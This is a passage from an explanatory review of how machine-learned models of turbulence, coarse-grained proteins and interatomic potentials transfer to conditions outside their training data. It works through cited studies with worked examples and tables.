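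The second part concerns how much data a closure needs. Let N be the number of independent snapshots of the fully detailed system, and d the number of effective dimensions of its attractor. The distance between the learned closure and c* shrinks no faster than N^(−1/(d + 2)). The error from averaging a statistic directly over the same snapshots shrinks as N^(−1/2). If d is 10, halving the closure's error takes at least about 4,100 times as much data, while halving the direct average's error takes 4 times as much. In turbulence, d grows with the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. Wang and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough data to train a good closure could compute the long-run statistics directly from that data, without the closure.

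That conclusion is strongest if the closure works only under the conditions its training data came from. A closure that also worked elsewhere would be worth training. But Wang and colleagues point out that c* changes with the Reynolds number and boundary shape, so they expect transfer only where the long-run distribution of states stays similar.

The data argument may also overstate how much data many closures in use need. The theorem measures data in snapshots of the whole system, but each snapshot provides thousands of training examples for a closure that uses only a few neighbouring cells. Learned closures have done well in some turbulence tests, usually with a lot of detailed data.

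Wang and colleagues propose replacing the solver entirely with a neural operator, a network that can be trained on fine grids and run on coarse ones. They prove that its long-run statistics are accurate if its one-step error is small enough and the attractor is hyperbolic, a condition on how nearby trajectories separate. But on a coarse grid, the network's input also lacks the small scales, so each coarse state has several possible futures.

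### Beads that hide several states

Molecular simulations have the same problem in a more tractable form. An all-atom simulation of a protein computes the motion of every atom, including those in the surrounding water. A coarse-grained model replaces groups of atoms with beads and usually leaves out the water. The potential of mean force, W(R), gives every arrangement R of the beads its correct probability. Its slope gives the average force on the beads over all positions of the hidden atoms for a given R, which is again a conditional average.

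According to statistical mechanics, a hidden state of a molecule at a fixed temperature T has a probability proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the state's energy and R here is the gas constant. A researcher can therefore hold the beads still, simulate the hidden atoms around them and average the forces. A turbulent flow has no such simple formula. Park, Chennakesavalu and Rotskoff (2026), in *Scaling Transferable Coarse-graining with Mean Force Matching*, compared this averaging with the usual method, which trains on fluctuating instantaneous forces. A network trained on 2,000 averaged examples had a lower error on unseen proteins than one trained on 750,000 instantaneous examples.

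Even a perfect potential of mean force belongs to one temperature. Suppose that a bead hides one state at energy 0 and ten states at 5 kJ/mol. Its effective free energy is

F = −RT ln(1 + 10 e^(−5/RT))

As the temperature rises from 300 K to 400 K, RT increases from 2.49 to 3.33 kJ/mol and F falls from −2.1 to −3.9 kJ/mol. The energies of the states do not change, but the higher temperature makes the ten upper states more accessible.

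The difference matters when the bead can also take another shape. Suppose that shape has a single hidden state at −3 kJ/mol, so its free energy is −3 kJ/mol at every temperature. The bead then takes the many-state shape 41% of the time at 300 K and 57% of the time at 400 K. A model that kept the 300 K value of F would predict 43% at 400 K and get the more common shape wrong.

Chemists call this a failure of transferability, which is a coarse model's ability to stay accurate at other temperatures or pressures, or for other molecules. A separate requirement, representability, is that the model can reproduce a given property under the conditions it was fitted to. At 300 K the average energy of the hidden states is +2.9 kJ/mol. A simulation that used the fitted potential as the energy would give −2.1 kJ/mol, although it would get the probability of every arrangement right.

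Both failures occur because the potential of mean force is a free energy, W = U − TS, where U is the average energy and S the entropy. W therefore falls by S for each kelvin of warming. In the bead example, S at 300 K is 0.0167 kJ/mol per kelvin. A modeller who knew this value would extrapolate F to −3.8 kJ/mol at 400 K, close to the true −3.9 kJ/mol. A potential that stores only W doesn't include S, so it can't be extrapolated this way.

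Venturin and Clementi (2026), in *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins*, built the relation between U and S into a network's structure. They tested it on chignolin, a protein of ten amino acids, using one bead per amino acid. They trained the temperature-aware model on all-atom simulations at 320 K and 380 K, and two ordinary models on one temperature each. The table gives the stability of the folded state relative to all other states in kcal/mol (1 kcal is 4.18 kJ). Negative values mean the protein is mostly unfolded.

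| Temperature | All-atom simulation | Trained at 320 K | Trained at 380 K | Temperature-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 320 K | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 350 K | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 380 K | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 400 K | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model trained at 320 K fails as the bead example suggests, predicting a mostly unfolded protein at 400 K. The temperature-aware model is closer to the all-atom result at most temperatures, but its predicted stability still falls too fast, by 2.1 kcal/mol over the range instead of 0.8. The all-atom values have uncertainties of 0.2 to 0.8 kcal/mol, so the model's remaining errors are hard to judge from this test. Its heat capacity predictions, which ordinary coarse potentials cannot supply, were poor outside the training temperatures until Venturin and Clementi added a correction that needed only 250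 simulation snapshots at each extra temperature and no retraining.

### A protein model on unseen sequences

New molecules at the same temperature should be an easier test than a new temperature. If the beads' surroundings resemble those in training, the hidden atoms around them behave similarly, and the average forces still apply. *Navigating protein landscapes with a machine-learned transferable coarse-grained model* (Charron, Bonneau and colleagues, 2025) tests a model on new molecules. An earlier model, from *Machine learning coarse-grained potentials of protein thermodynamics*, covered twelve proteins with a single potential, but its training data included all twelve.

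Charron and colleagues represent each amino acid by five beads, or four for glycine, and leave out the water. The effective energy combines a neural network's prediction with a few simple terms that keep bonds intact and stop beads from overlapping, but cannot fold a protein by themselves. They trained the network on all-atom simulations of 50 small protein domains in their folded states and about 1,200 pairs of very short peptides, which provide examples of amino acids coming very close together. They also trained it on deliberately distorted structures, so that it would not predict strong, spurious forces in arrangements the simulations never reached.

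They then used the model zero-shot on proteins whose closest matches in the training or validation data had only 16% to 40% sequence similarity. The model folded and unfolded all four small, fast-folding test proteins, and for three of them the native structure was correctly the most stable state. Two larger proteins, with 54 and 73 amino acids, folded from fully stretched chains to the right structure. Full folding simulations of these two were impractical with all atoms, but the coarse model is several orders of magnitude faster. In another test, a disordered peptide folded into a helix beside the protein it binds in nature but not beside ubiquitin, an unrelated protein, although the training data contained no protein complexes.

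The model predicted energies less precisely. Its predicted changes in stability for a set of ubiquitin mutations had a correlation of 0.63 with experiment and an average error of 1.25 kcal/mol. At room temperature, that error corresponds to a factor of about eight in the ratio of folded to unfolded protein. Charron and colleagues report that the correlation is comparable to that of all-atom methods.

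These results fit the theory. A new sequence arranges the same 20 kinds of amino acid differently, and the peptide pairs used in training already covered many of the close contacts between them. An unfamiliar protein can therefore consist largely of contacts the model was trained on. Charron and colleagues don't expect the model to work at other temperatures or pressures, because its training data came from one set of conditions.

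Some failures of Charron's model have little to do with temperature. For BBA, the fourth fast-folding protein, the model made the unfolded state more stable than the folded one. BBA contains both a helix and a sheet, and earlier coarse models had also struggled with it. Park and colleagues found a fully folded state of BBA with two newer network designs trained on 100,000 averaged forces, but not with SchNet, the older design that Charron's model builds on. This suggests that the network and the noise in its training data were part of the problem. But the SchNet models in that comparison also failed to fold Trp-cage, a protein that Charron's model folds. Park's models used three beads per amino acid instead of the five in Charron's, so the choice of beads may matter as well.

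Charron's model makes disordered proteins, which have no fixed shape, too compact and structured. One likely reason is that all the larger proteins in its training data were folded.

Park and colleagues report that their models were inaccurate in the rarely visited region between the folded and unfolded states, as do Venturin and Clementi. This region forms a barrier whose height largely determines how fast a protein folds. Folding speed also depends on friction from the missing water, and a potential of mean force leaves out the memory and noise terms that include this friction. A coarse model can therefore predict a protein's shapes correctly but misjudge how long it takes to change between them.

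## Do learned flow models carry over to new Reynolds numbers, grids and equations?

Modellers train turbulence closures on detailed simulations, which are computationally feasible only at moderate Reynolds numbers. A closure's value therefore depends largely on whether it also works at higher Reynolds numbers, on other grids or for other equations.

### What a turbulence closure predicts

A direct numerical simulation resolves every eddy in a flow, while a large-eddy simulation computes only the larger ones on a coarse grid. The equation for the large eddies comes from averaging the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of ordinary fluids, over a distance Δ, the filter width. If u is the velocity and a bar marks an average, the result for an incompressible flow is

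∂ū/∂t + ∇·(ūū) = −∇p̄ + ν∇²ū − ∇·τ + f̄

Here p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any force that drives the flow. The new term contains the sub-filter stress τ, with components

τᵢⱼ = (average of uᵢuⱼ) − ūᵢūⱼ

If two neighbouring points have velocities 1 and 3, the average of the squares is 5 and the square of the average is 4, so τ, the difference, is 1. If both velocities are 2, the average velocity is still 2 but τ is 0. The coarse grid stores only the average velocity, so a closure has to estimate τ from the coarse flow. Overall, τ removes energy from the large eddies, although in some places the small eddies return energy to them.

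Agdestein and Sanderse (2026), in *Approaching the optimal closure*, trained networks to predict τ at each grid point from the velocity gradient Ā at the same point. Ā consists of nine numbers, which give the rate of change of each velocity component in each direction. The closure has the form

τ ≈ Δ²|Ā|² m(Ā/|Ā|)

where m is the network. The factor in front has the units of a stress, and the network receives only the pattern of the gradient without its size. Doubling every velocity therefore doesn't give the network an unfamiliar input.

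The study compared three network designs. The first was a plain network with no built-in rotational symmetry. The second was a group-convolutional network, whose weights were tied so that rotating or reflecting the input by any of the 48 symmetries of a cube transforms the output in the same way. The third was a tensor-basis network, which wrote the stress as a weighted sum of seven matrices built from the gradient and predicted the weights from quantities that rotation doesn't change. The training data came from turbulence in a box with a steady energy supply, at three viscosities and three filter widths.

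On a new run at one of the training viscosities, the tensor-basis network had a relative stress error of 44.1%, the plain network 44.8% and the group-convolutional network 44.9%, with about 3,000 parameters each. A model with seven constant weights and no network had an error of 44.2%. Agdestein and Sanderse estimated the lowest possible error by sorting the training data into bins with similar gradients and fitting the average stress in each bin, which gave 43.9%. This is the optimal closure from the last section for the case where the closure uses only the gradient at a single point, so a larger network of any design with that input would barely reduce the error.

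The networks with built-in symmetry reached this floor with about 120 parameters, while the plain network needed 25 times as many. The plain network had almost learned the symmetry from the data. Averaging its predictions over all 48 orientations made them exactly symmetric but barely changed their accuracy. Building in the symmetry made the networks smaller and their training more reproducible, but it did not improve the best result. It might help more when data are scarce.

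Although these closures had a stress error of 44%, the large-eddy simulations that used them closely matched the reference distribution of energy over eddy sizes. They underestimated how often energy flows back to larger eddies, which happens at 22% of points in the reference flow but only about 10% with the networks. Averaging over many possible small-scale states removes much of this backward flow.

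### How a dimensionless input moves a new case inside the range

None of these networks takes viscosity as an input. In a more viscous flow, eddies smaller than the filter hold less of the energy, so the same gradient pattern should give a smaller stress, but the networks still use the proportion they learned in training. In tests by Agdestein and Sanderse, such closures removed too much energy when the flow near the filter width was less turbulent than in training, and too little when it was more turbulent.

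Their remedy was one additional input, the filter-scale Reynolds number

Re_Δ = Δ²‖Ā‖/ν

where ‖Ā‖ is the root-mean-square gradient over the whole box. Standard turbulence theory has ‖Ā‖ falling roughly as Δ^(−2/3) and depending little on viscosity, so Re_Δ grows approximately as Δ^(4/3)/ν. If viscosity and filter width affect the stress mainly through this combination, a new viscosity can be an old value of Re_Δ.

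The training viscosities ran from 1.5 to 4.0 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and the filter widths from 2 to 4 grid cells, so by the formula, Δ^(4/3)/ν ranged from 0.6 to 4.2. The held-out viscosity was 1.0, a third below the lowest one in training. At that viscosity, a filter 2.5 cells wide gives 3.4, inside the training range, and a filter 5 cells wide gives 8.5, about twice the largest training value. Both tests extrapolate in viscosity, but only the second extrapolates in Re_Δ.

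With Re_Δ as an input, the tensor-basis and group-convolutional closures drained close to the right amount of energy over most of the tested range, but the tensor-basis closure drained about 1.5 times too much at the largest Re_Δ. The tensor-basis network's stress error at the held-out viscosity fell only from 48.6% to 48.2%, because most of it still came from using a single point. Plain and symmetric networks gained about equally, so the improvement came from the input, not the architecture.

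The extra input works only if it varies properly in the training data. Agdestein and Sanderse note that an earlier closure also had a viscosity input but was trained on data from a single viscosity. The input changed only when the filter width or the local gradient did, so the network could not learn the separate effect of viscosity. The early ACE models had the same problem with carbon dioxide and sea temperature.

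The harder test was a Taylor–Green vortex, a smooth pattern of vortices that breaks up into turbulence and then decays because no force sustains it. Its values of Re_Δ, from 313 to 813, fell within the range of the box simulations. For each closure, the table gives the median rate at which it drained energy, as a multiple of the true rate, and the average error of the simulated Taylor–Green flow. The filter is 2.5 cells wide throughout. Dynamic Smagorinsky and Clark's model are standard closures without machine learning.

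| Closure | Energy drain, forced box | Energy drain, Taylor–Green | Flow error, Taylor–Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Dynamic Smagorinsky | 1.51 | 2.11 | 0.53 |
| Clark | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Plain network | 1.36 | 2.01 | 0.53 |
| Plain network with Re_Δ | 1.27 | 1.74 | 0.55 |
| Group-convolutional | 1.38 | 2.07 | 0.53 |
| Group-convolutional with Re_Δ | 1.28 | 1.80 | 0.55 |
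| Tensor-basis | 1.34 | 1.99 | 0.49 |
| Tensor-basis with Re_Δ | 1.27 | 1.78 | 0.52 |

Every network drained far too much energy from the Taylor–Green flow. Adding Re_Δ as an input removed part of the excess, but the flow error became slightly worse. With a filter 5 cells wide, Re_Δ instead increased the drain, from 1.37 to 1.59 times the true rate for the tensor-basis network. Agdestein and Sanderse explain that a decaying, half-developed flow has less energy below the filter than a steadily forced one at the same Re_Δ. Re_Δ alone cannot distinguish the two flows, so a case can be inside the range of every input and still be out-of-distribution. Clark's model did about as well at the 5-cell width, but its simulations blew up at both wider ones.

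The tests went moderately beyond the training data. The Reynolds number for the whole flow, based on medium-sized eddies, ranged from 199 to 320 in training and reached 394 in testing. All the flows were in periodic boxes, without the walls that complicate most engineering flows.

### Closures that need retraining

A network can also learn to correct the errors of one particular solver. Suriyanarayanan, Chakraborty and Maulik (2026) deliberately train one to do this in *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics*. They run a coarse simulation next to a detailed one and pull the coarse flow toward the detailed flow with a force proportional to the difference between them. They then train a network to predict the differences from the coarse flow alone, and its prediction replaces the force. The force corrects everything that is wrong with the coarse simulation,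 including both the missing eddies and the solver's own numerical errors.

A learned closure is tied to the numerical scheme it was trained with, meaning the method the solver uses to approximate derivatives on its grid. A closure trained with one scheme in two dimensions supplied too little energy when the solver used a scheme with stronger artificial damping, and too much when the damping was weaker. Training on two schemes, with a label identifying the one in use, solved the problem for those two. The average kinetic energy was then within 10% of the reference, compared with errors of 23% and 57% for two standard closures. On a third scheme, for which the network had no label, the simulation's energy rose to about a hundred times the true value in the worst case. Retraining only the parameters tied to the label, about 2% of the network, on an eighth of the original amount of data brought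 the energy back to the reference.

Transfer to a higher Reynolds number worked better. Suriyanarayanan and colleagues trained a closure on three-dimensional turbulence at a Reynolds number of 36 (also based on medium-sized eddies) and applied it at 113 without retraining. The simulation stayed stable, with kinetic energy close to the reference, while the dynamic Smagorinsky model became unstable in the same test. But the learned correction was too weak for the smallest eddies on the grid, leaving them with too little energy. Fine-tuning recovered most of the missing energy.

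The jump in Reynolds number from 36 to 113 is smaller than it looks because the researchers also refined the coarse grid, from 32 to 64 cells per side. A cell was about 4.6 times the size of the smallest eddies at the lower Reynolds number and about 4.8 times at the higher one. That ratio matters most to a closure, and by that measure the new flow was nearly in-distribution, much like the held-out viscosity with the narrow filter. The velocities also happened to be similar, which mattered because the network takes them without rescaling. Suriyanarayanan and colleagues remark that other successful transfers to new Reynolds numbers also kept the grid size, relative to the smaller eddies, close to its training value. Raising the Reynolds number on a fixed grid, as someone with limited computing power would, is a harder problem.

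Retraining only part of a network can be enough. In *Stable a posteriori LES of 2D turbulence using convolutional neural networks*, Guan and colleagues (2021) adapted a closure for two-dimensional turbulence to a higher Reynolds number by keeping its first eight layers and retraining the later ones on a small amount of new data. Keeping the early layers is usual in image recognition, where they detect edges and textures common to all photographs. Studies that kept the early layers reached Reynolds numbers 10 to 16 times higher than in training.

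However, *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (Subel et al., 2022) found that retraining the earliest layers worked best for two-dimensional turbulence. These layers act as filters that pick out structures of particular sizes. A new flow divides its energy differently among eddy sizes, so the network mostly needs new filters. The lesson from photographs fails here because a new flow changes the scales of the input, whereas a new image task mostly changes the categories.

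### Networks that replace the whole solver

Many emulators replace the whole solver, so they lose the known equation that a closure keeps. Some are neural operators. Others are general models trained on simulations of many equations, which a user can then apply or fine-tune. Examples include PROSE-PDE and PDE-Transformer, both from 2025, and Walrus, which focuses on fluid-like systems. Training on many equations widens the training regime, but a new equation still has to resemble the old ones in some way that the network can use.

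Many researchers have only enough computing time for a few dozen simulations. With them in mind, *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (Nguyen and Sandfeld, 2026) compares five kinds of network on two-dimensional systems, using 100 training simulations for each system. One is a U-Net, an older design that processes an image through layers of local filters at several resolutions, adapted so that opposite edges of the image join, as they do in the simulated systems. The others include a vision transformer, PDE-Transformer, and AFNO, the Fourier-based network in the weather emulator FourCastNet.

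One set of tests changed only the type of starting state, keeping each equation and its parameters fixed. In the Gray–Scott system, two chemicals react and spread to form patterns. The networks trained on random starting states, then predicted 100 steps from lines and blobs. On values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the U-Net's average error was 0.040 for lines and 0.043 for blobs, compared with 0.028 for random states. The vision transformer's errors were 67 and 206, but it had already failed on random states, with an error of 9. In a model of defects moving through a crystal, the U-Net trained on dense tangles of defect loops and predicted the growth of a few isolated loops well.

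The U-Net's advantage probably comes from its inductive bias. It computes each new value mainly from neighbouring values, as these equations do, so it needs fewer examples to learn the rest. On the crystal system, the U-Net reached a low error with only about 20 simulations. The result doesn't count against pretrained models, since every network was trained from scratch on each system. The scaling also made the test easier, because it used each simulation's lowest and highest values over all time steps, which a user would not know in advance, and removed any difference in amplitude between old and new cases.

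Li, Zahr and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure*, tried to handle new equations without retraining. Their network receives up to five worked examples from the new equation, each pairing a coarse solution with an accurate one. It then predicts the accurate solution for a new case from that case's coarse solution. The examples determine which correction the network applies, much as examples in a prompt steer a language model.

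One study trained a small network of 255,364 parameters on 560 equations from eight families, which describe how a quantity moves and spreads along a line. On new equations from these families, the average error was 39.3% for the coarse solutions and 3.7% for the network's predictions. When the coefficient that sets the speed of movement lay up to 10% outside its training range, the network's error was 4.4%. When the network was given examples from the wrong equation, its error rose to 11.5%. This is three times the error with the right examples but still far below that of the coarse solutions, so a good part of the correction must be common to all the equations in a family.

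In this test, "new equation" means new coefficients in a known family of equations, mostly within the training range. On the second test system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, the average error fell from 29.2% to 4.4%. But the five examples came from the same simulation as the query, at other moments in the same short interval, so a user who had them would already have run the accurate solver on that case. In the more informative tests, which used examples only from earlier moments, the error was 2.9% for queries up to 0.1 time units past the training interval and 6.6% for queries up to 0.25 units past it. The 6.6% error fell to 5.1% when the training data for other coefficients covered the later times.

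For this equation, Li and colleagues also tested coefficient values outside the training range, and the error rose only from 4.4% to 4.6%. But the problem was easier at the new values, where the coarse solutions were off by only 17.7%. The network removed 85% of the coarse solver's error inside the range and 74% outside it. Wrong examples raised the error here to 52%, well above that of the uncorrected coarse solution.

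### Finer grids than those in training

Neural operators are attractive partly because a user can train one on a coarse grid and run it on a fine one. An ordinary convolutional network depends on its grid, since a filter three cells wide covers half the distance when the cells are half as large. Charalampopoulos and Sapsis (2021), in *Machine-learning energy-preserving nonlocal closures for turbulent fluid flows and inertial tracers*, point out that a closure therefore has to use more neighbouring points as the resolution increases. A Fourier-based operator avoids the problem by applying its weights to waves of a given length, whatever the grid.

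A model that runs on a finer grid may still predict the finer detail incorrectly. A grid with 64 points along a side can represent waves with up to 32 oscillations, so training data on that grid contain no examples of the waves with 33 to 128 oscillations that appear on 256 points. Short waves also look like longer ones on a coarse grid. Squaring a wave with 20 oscillations produces one with 40, which has the same values at 64 grid points as a wave with 24. A network with nonlinear layers makes such errors internally during training, and its weights adjust to them. These errors change on the finer grid, so weights that compensated for them can become wrong.

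The experiment by Adcock and colleagues with rougher starting states shows that some transfer to smaller scales is possible when the system is insensitive to them. The flow studies provide less evidence. Agdestein and Sanderse varied the filter width but kept 128 grid points per side in every large-eddy simulation, and they list transfer to other resolutions as untested. Nguyen and Sandfeld trained and tested on 64 × 64 points. Suriyanarayanan and colleagues ran their closure on a grid twice as fine as in training, but the flow had correspondingly smaller eddies. Doubling the resolution of the same flow is a different test, because it shrinks the cells relative to the eddies and so changes how much the closure has to correct.

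### How errors grow in a rollout

A simple formula shows how fast small errors can build up in a rollout. Suppose that each step adds an error of size δ and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After n steps the error is at most

δ (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

Suppose each step of an emulator's rollout multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error δ. With δ = 0.001 and L = 0.95, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.02, because old errors fade. With L = 1 it reaches 0.1 after 100 steps, and with L = 1.05 it reaches 2.6. A one-step test measures δ but not L. Both can also grow during the rollout as the emulator drifts out of its training regime. Charalampopoulos and Sapsis saw their first coarse model of a turbulent jet become unstable this way.

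The errors often start at small scales. Neural networks tend to learn smooth, large-scale patterns before fine detail, a tendency called spectral bias. The usual training objective makes this worse because small eddies have little energy. In the standard theory of turbulence, the energy at wavenumber k (the number of oscillations per unit length) falls as k^(−5/3). Eddies more than 100 times smaller than the largest ones therefore hold less than 5% of the energy, so a network that omitted them entirely could still have an R² above 0.95.

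Suriyanarayanan and colleagues encountered this bias when choosing the strength of the pull between their coarse and detailed simulations. A stronger pull made the two flows agree better, but the remaining difference was mostly weak, small-scale fluctuations that were harder for the network to learn, so they settled on a weaker pull.

Errors in the fine detail of a flow spread to the large-scale flow, which users care about. The equations of fluid flow multiply velocities by their gradients, and multiplying two waves produces waves with the sum and the difference of their wavenumbers. Two fine waves with 40 and 41 oscillations across the domain therefore produce a wave with a single oscillation, as wide as the domain. If the small eddies drain too little energy, energy also piles up at the smallest scales on the grid, which is how large-eddy simulations usually blow up.

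Researchers have several remedies, and have measured some of them better than others.

The clearest measured gains come from physical constraints. Charalampopoulos and Sapsis trained closures for a jet model with a penalty for breaking the rule that a flow's movement of its own momentum cannot create or destroy kinetic energy. The penalty reduced the error by 26% on average for a one-dimensional version of the model and by 29% for a two-dimensional one. The gain was notably larger on flows absent from the training data, including other Reynolds numbers and very different jet shapes. The constraint requires no knowledge of the particular flow, which helps explain why it carries over.

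Another approach is to train the emulator on its own mistakes. Charalampopoulos and Sapsis first trained their model normally, then ran it forward and trained it again to return from the states it had drifted to. Adding noise to the inputs applies the same idea with less computation. When Suriyanarayanan and colleagues fine-tuned their closure for the higher Reynolds number, they added fine-grained noise to some inputs and adjusted the targets so that the network learned to remove it. The simulation remained stable, but the network supplied slightly too little energy, probably because it had learned to treat some real small-scale motion as noise. They did not report a version without noise, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

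Giving the network the recent past also helps. In the crystal system, Nguyen and Sandfeld found much lower errors with five or seven past states than with one. The network received only one of the system's four interacting fields, so the past states carried information about the others. This is the memory term described in the last section. Nguyen and Sandfeld also trained the network to predict the change from one step to the next instead of the whole new state, and report that this makes long rollouts much more stable. Even so, noise appeared late in the U-Net's Gray–Scott rollouts.

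Training a network to match the energy at each scale directly is less reliable. Suriyanarayanan and colleagues added a term for this to their training objective for three-dimensional turbulence. Increasing its weight improved the energy distribution but worsened the pointwise predictions and eventually destabilized training. When they fine-tuned the network for a higher Reynolds number, it did better without the term.

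### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can predict a system's motion accurately without having learned the law that produces it, and this matters when the task changes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the paths of planets, which it did very well. They then asked whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which a planet's acceleration follows from the gravitational force on it, and that force is proportional to 1/r² at distance r.

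Accurate orbit predictions cannot show whether a model has organized its knowledge around forces, so the researchers tested its inductive bias. They gave it a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and looked at how it extrapolated. A model that had learned to use forces should need only a few examples, but this model's force predictions were poor. When the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a simple formula that fits the data, to extract the law behind those predictions, the resulting formula made no physical sense.

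The result makes sense because a network that recognizes which ellipse a planet is on can continue the orbit without any concept of force. Kepler found that orbits around a single star are ellipses decades before Newton. For circular orbits, the force law is easy to derive from Kepler's description. The acceleration is 4π²r/T², where T is the time for one revolution, and Kepler's third law says that T² is proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². But training a network to predict the next position doesn't reward it for deriving this law. Both descriptions therefore fit the training data, as Ŝ and Ŝ + g both did earlier, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

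*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply, accepts the finding and notes that the force law did not emerge even with a network the size of the language model GPT-2 and up to 20 billion tokens of training data (tokens are the units in which a transformer reads its input). To explain this, it argues that inductive biases guide which description a transformer learns.

Good predictions of one quantity can't be assumed to carry over to another, though the test may be too strict for some uses of an emulator. An engineer who wants orbits of the familiar kind doesn't need the force, and the model's failure on forces did not make its orbits worse. A network might also contain the right information in a form that a few examples of fine-tuning cannot bring out. Still, Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on such tests also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the same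 physics. For example, a catalogue of ellipses would not cover a planet in a system with two stars, whose orbit is no longer an ellipse, but the same force law would.

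## Do learned models of atoms and molecules work on chemistry they never saw?

The transformer that predicted orbits could do so without learning a force law, but learned interatomic potentials are trained on forces directly. The forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation of the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each one. A simulation of moving atoms needs new forces about every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so one nanosecond takes about a million calculations, and DFT is practical for this only in small systems. Learned potentials are fast enough for much larger ones. But nobody can run DFT on more than a tiny share of the possible molecules and materials, so users routinely apply these potentials to chemistry absent from the training data.

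### Energy as a sum over atoms

Most learned potentials write the total energy E as a sum of contributions from single atoms:

E = Σᵢ Eᵢ(positions and elements of the atoms near atom i)

The force on an atom is the downhill slope of this energy, fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ, where rᵢ is the atom's position. "Near" means within a cutoff distance, often 5 to 6 ångströms, or three to four times the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A neural network computes every Eᵢ, and training adjusts the network until the total energies and forces match DFT. DFT does not assign an energy to each atom, so the training data constrain the Eᵢ only through the total energy and the forces.

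Because each Eᵢ depends only on an atom's neighbourhood, a potential trained on small molecules can run on a system of any size, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms. If every neighbourhood in a long polymer also occurs in the short building blocks used for training, the polymer's energy is a sum of terms the potential has already learned. Charron's protein model handled unseen sequences for much the same reason. The physicist Walter Kohn's principle of "near-sightedness" supports ignoring distant atoms, since in many materials a distant change barely affects the electrons around an atom.

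Electric charges are the main exception. Two opposite unit charges 10 Å apart in a vacuum attract each other with a force of 0.14 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å). For scale, breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes about 3.6 eV of energy. A potential with a 6 Å cutoff gives a force of exactly zero between these charges, and more training data cannot change that. In a liquid such as water, the surrounding molecules turn to cancel most of the force, so the omission matters less. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which local models described a liquid accurately but failed for its vapour and for small clusters. Local models have similar trouble at surfaces and interfaces.

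Many potentials extend their reach by message passing, in which each atom collects information from its neighbours, which have already collected some from theirs. Two rounds with a 6 Å cutoff reach 12 Å. But messages pass only between atoms within the cutoff, so the model still misses the interaction between two charges separated by 10 Å of empty space. A more direct remedy is to add the electrostatic energy explicitly. Latent Ewald summation does this using charges inferred from the ordinary energy and force data, and modellers can add it to existing local potentials.

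Nobody has settled how often the explicit term is necessary. Creed and colleagues note that some short-range models with a large enough effective cutoff pass tests that researchers once thought required the term, including one on salt clusters. Some long-range effects are not electrostatic. In cumulenes, chains of carbon atoms joined by double bonds, electrons spread along the molecule and couple its two ends.

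### From crystals to liquids and from molecules to bulk matter

A universal potential is trained on data that cover much of the periodic table, so that users can apply it to new systems without further training. MACE-MP-0, an early example, was trained on 1.58 million structures of crystals near their lowest-energy arrangement, but it also produced stable simulations of liquids and interfaces. MACE-OFF and eSEN-OMol, trained on small molecules and clusters, transferred to bulk liquids and solids.

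These successes are less surprising when we compare local neighbourhoods of atoms instead of whole structures. Creed and colleagues point out that crystals and disordered materials share many of these neighbourhoods, so even a liquid whose overall structure is new to a model can consist largely of familiar ones. They regard most current successes as sophisticated interpolation over broad data.

A stable simulation can still be inaccurate. *Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy by running 17 DFT simulations of metals, alloys, perovskites, layered compounds and molecular crystals at 293 to 1,500 K, then repeating them zero-shot with 15 universal potentials. The median force error was 0.166 eV/Å for the models with the smallest training sets and 0.054 eV/Å for the newest group, which was trained on several large datasets at once. The study also compared how often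 atoms lay at each distance from one another, with 0% error for a perfect match and 100% for the result a structureless gas would give. Most groups of models had average errors below 10% on most classes of material, and the best reached 0.9% for gold.

The averages hide some poor results. For the alloy Pt₃Co, UMA-M-P1, one of the newest models, had a structural error of 21.5%, compared with 12.2% for the much older MACE-MP-0. Errors in pressure did not fall steadily from one generation of models to the next. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the DFT pressure data in the large training sets.

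### Softening away from equilibrium

The crystal data used to train the early universal potentials come mostly from DFT runs that start with a plausible crystal and move its atoms to lower energy until the forces vanish. This biases the data toward small forces, because most samples lie near an energy minimum.

In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three such potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on higher-energy, less stable arrangements of atoms. The tests included 147 crystal surfaces, well over a hundred point defects such as missing atoms, and 470 paths along which a magnesium ion moves through a solid. All three models usually underestimated the energies. For more than 90% of 229 materials, they also predicted vibrations that were too slow, a sign that the forces pulling atoms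 back into place were too weak. Deng and colleagues call this softening.

Softening can be measured by fitting a line to a plot of predicted forces against DFT forces. The slope would be 1 if the model had no systematic error. It was below 1 for more than 90% of 1,000 compounds sampled during simulations at 1,000 K. In one lithium compound, CHGNet's slope was 0.86. Forces that are 14% too weak along a whole path lower its energy barrier by 14%, for example from 0.50 to 0.43 eV. The rate at which atoms cross a barrier is roughly proportional to e^(−barrier/kT). At room temperature, kT is 0.026 eV, so the simulated atoms would cross about 15 times too often.

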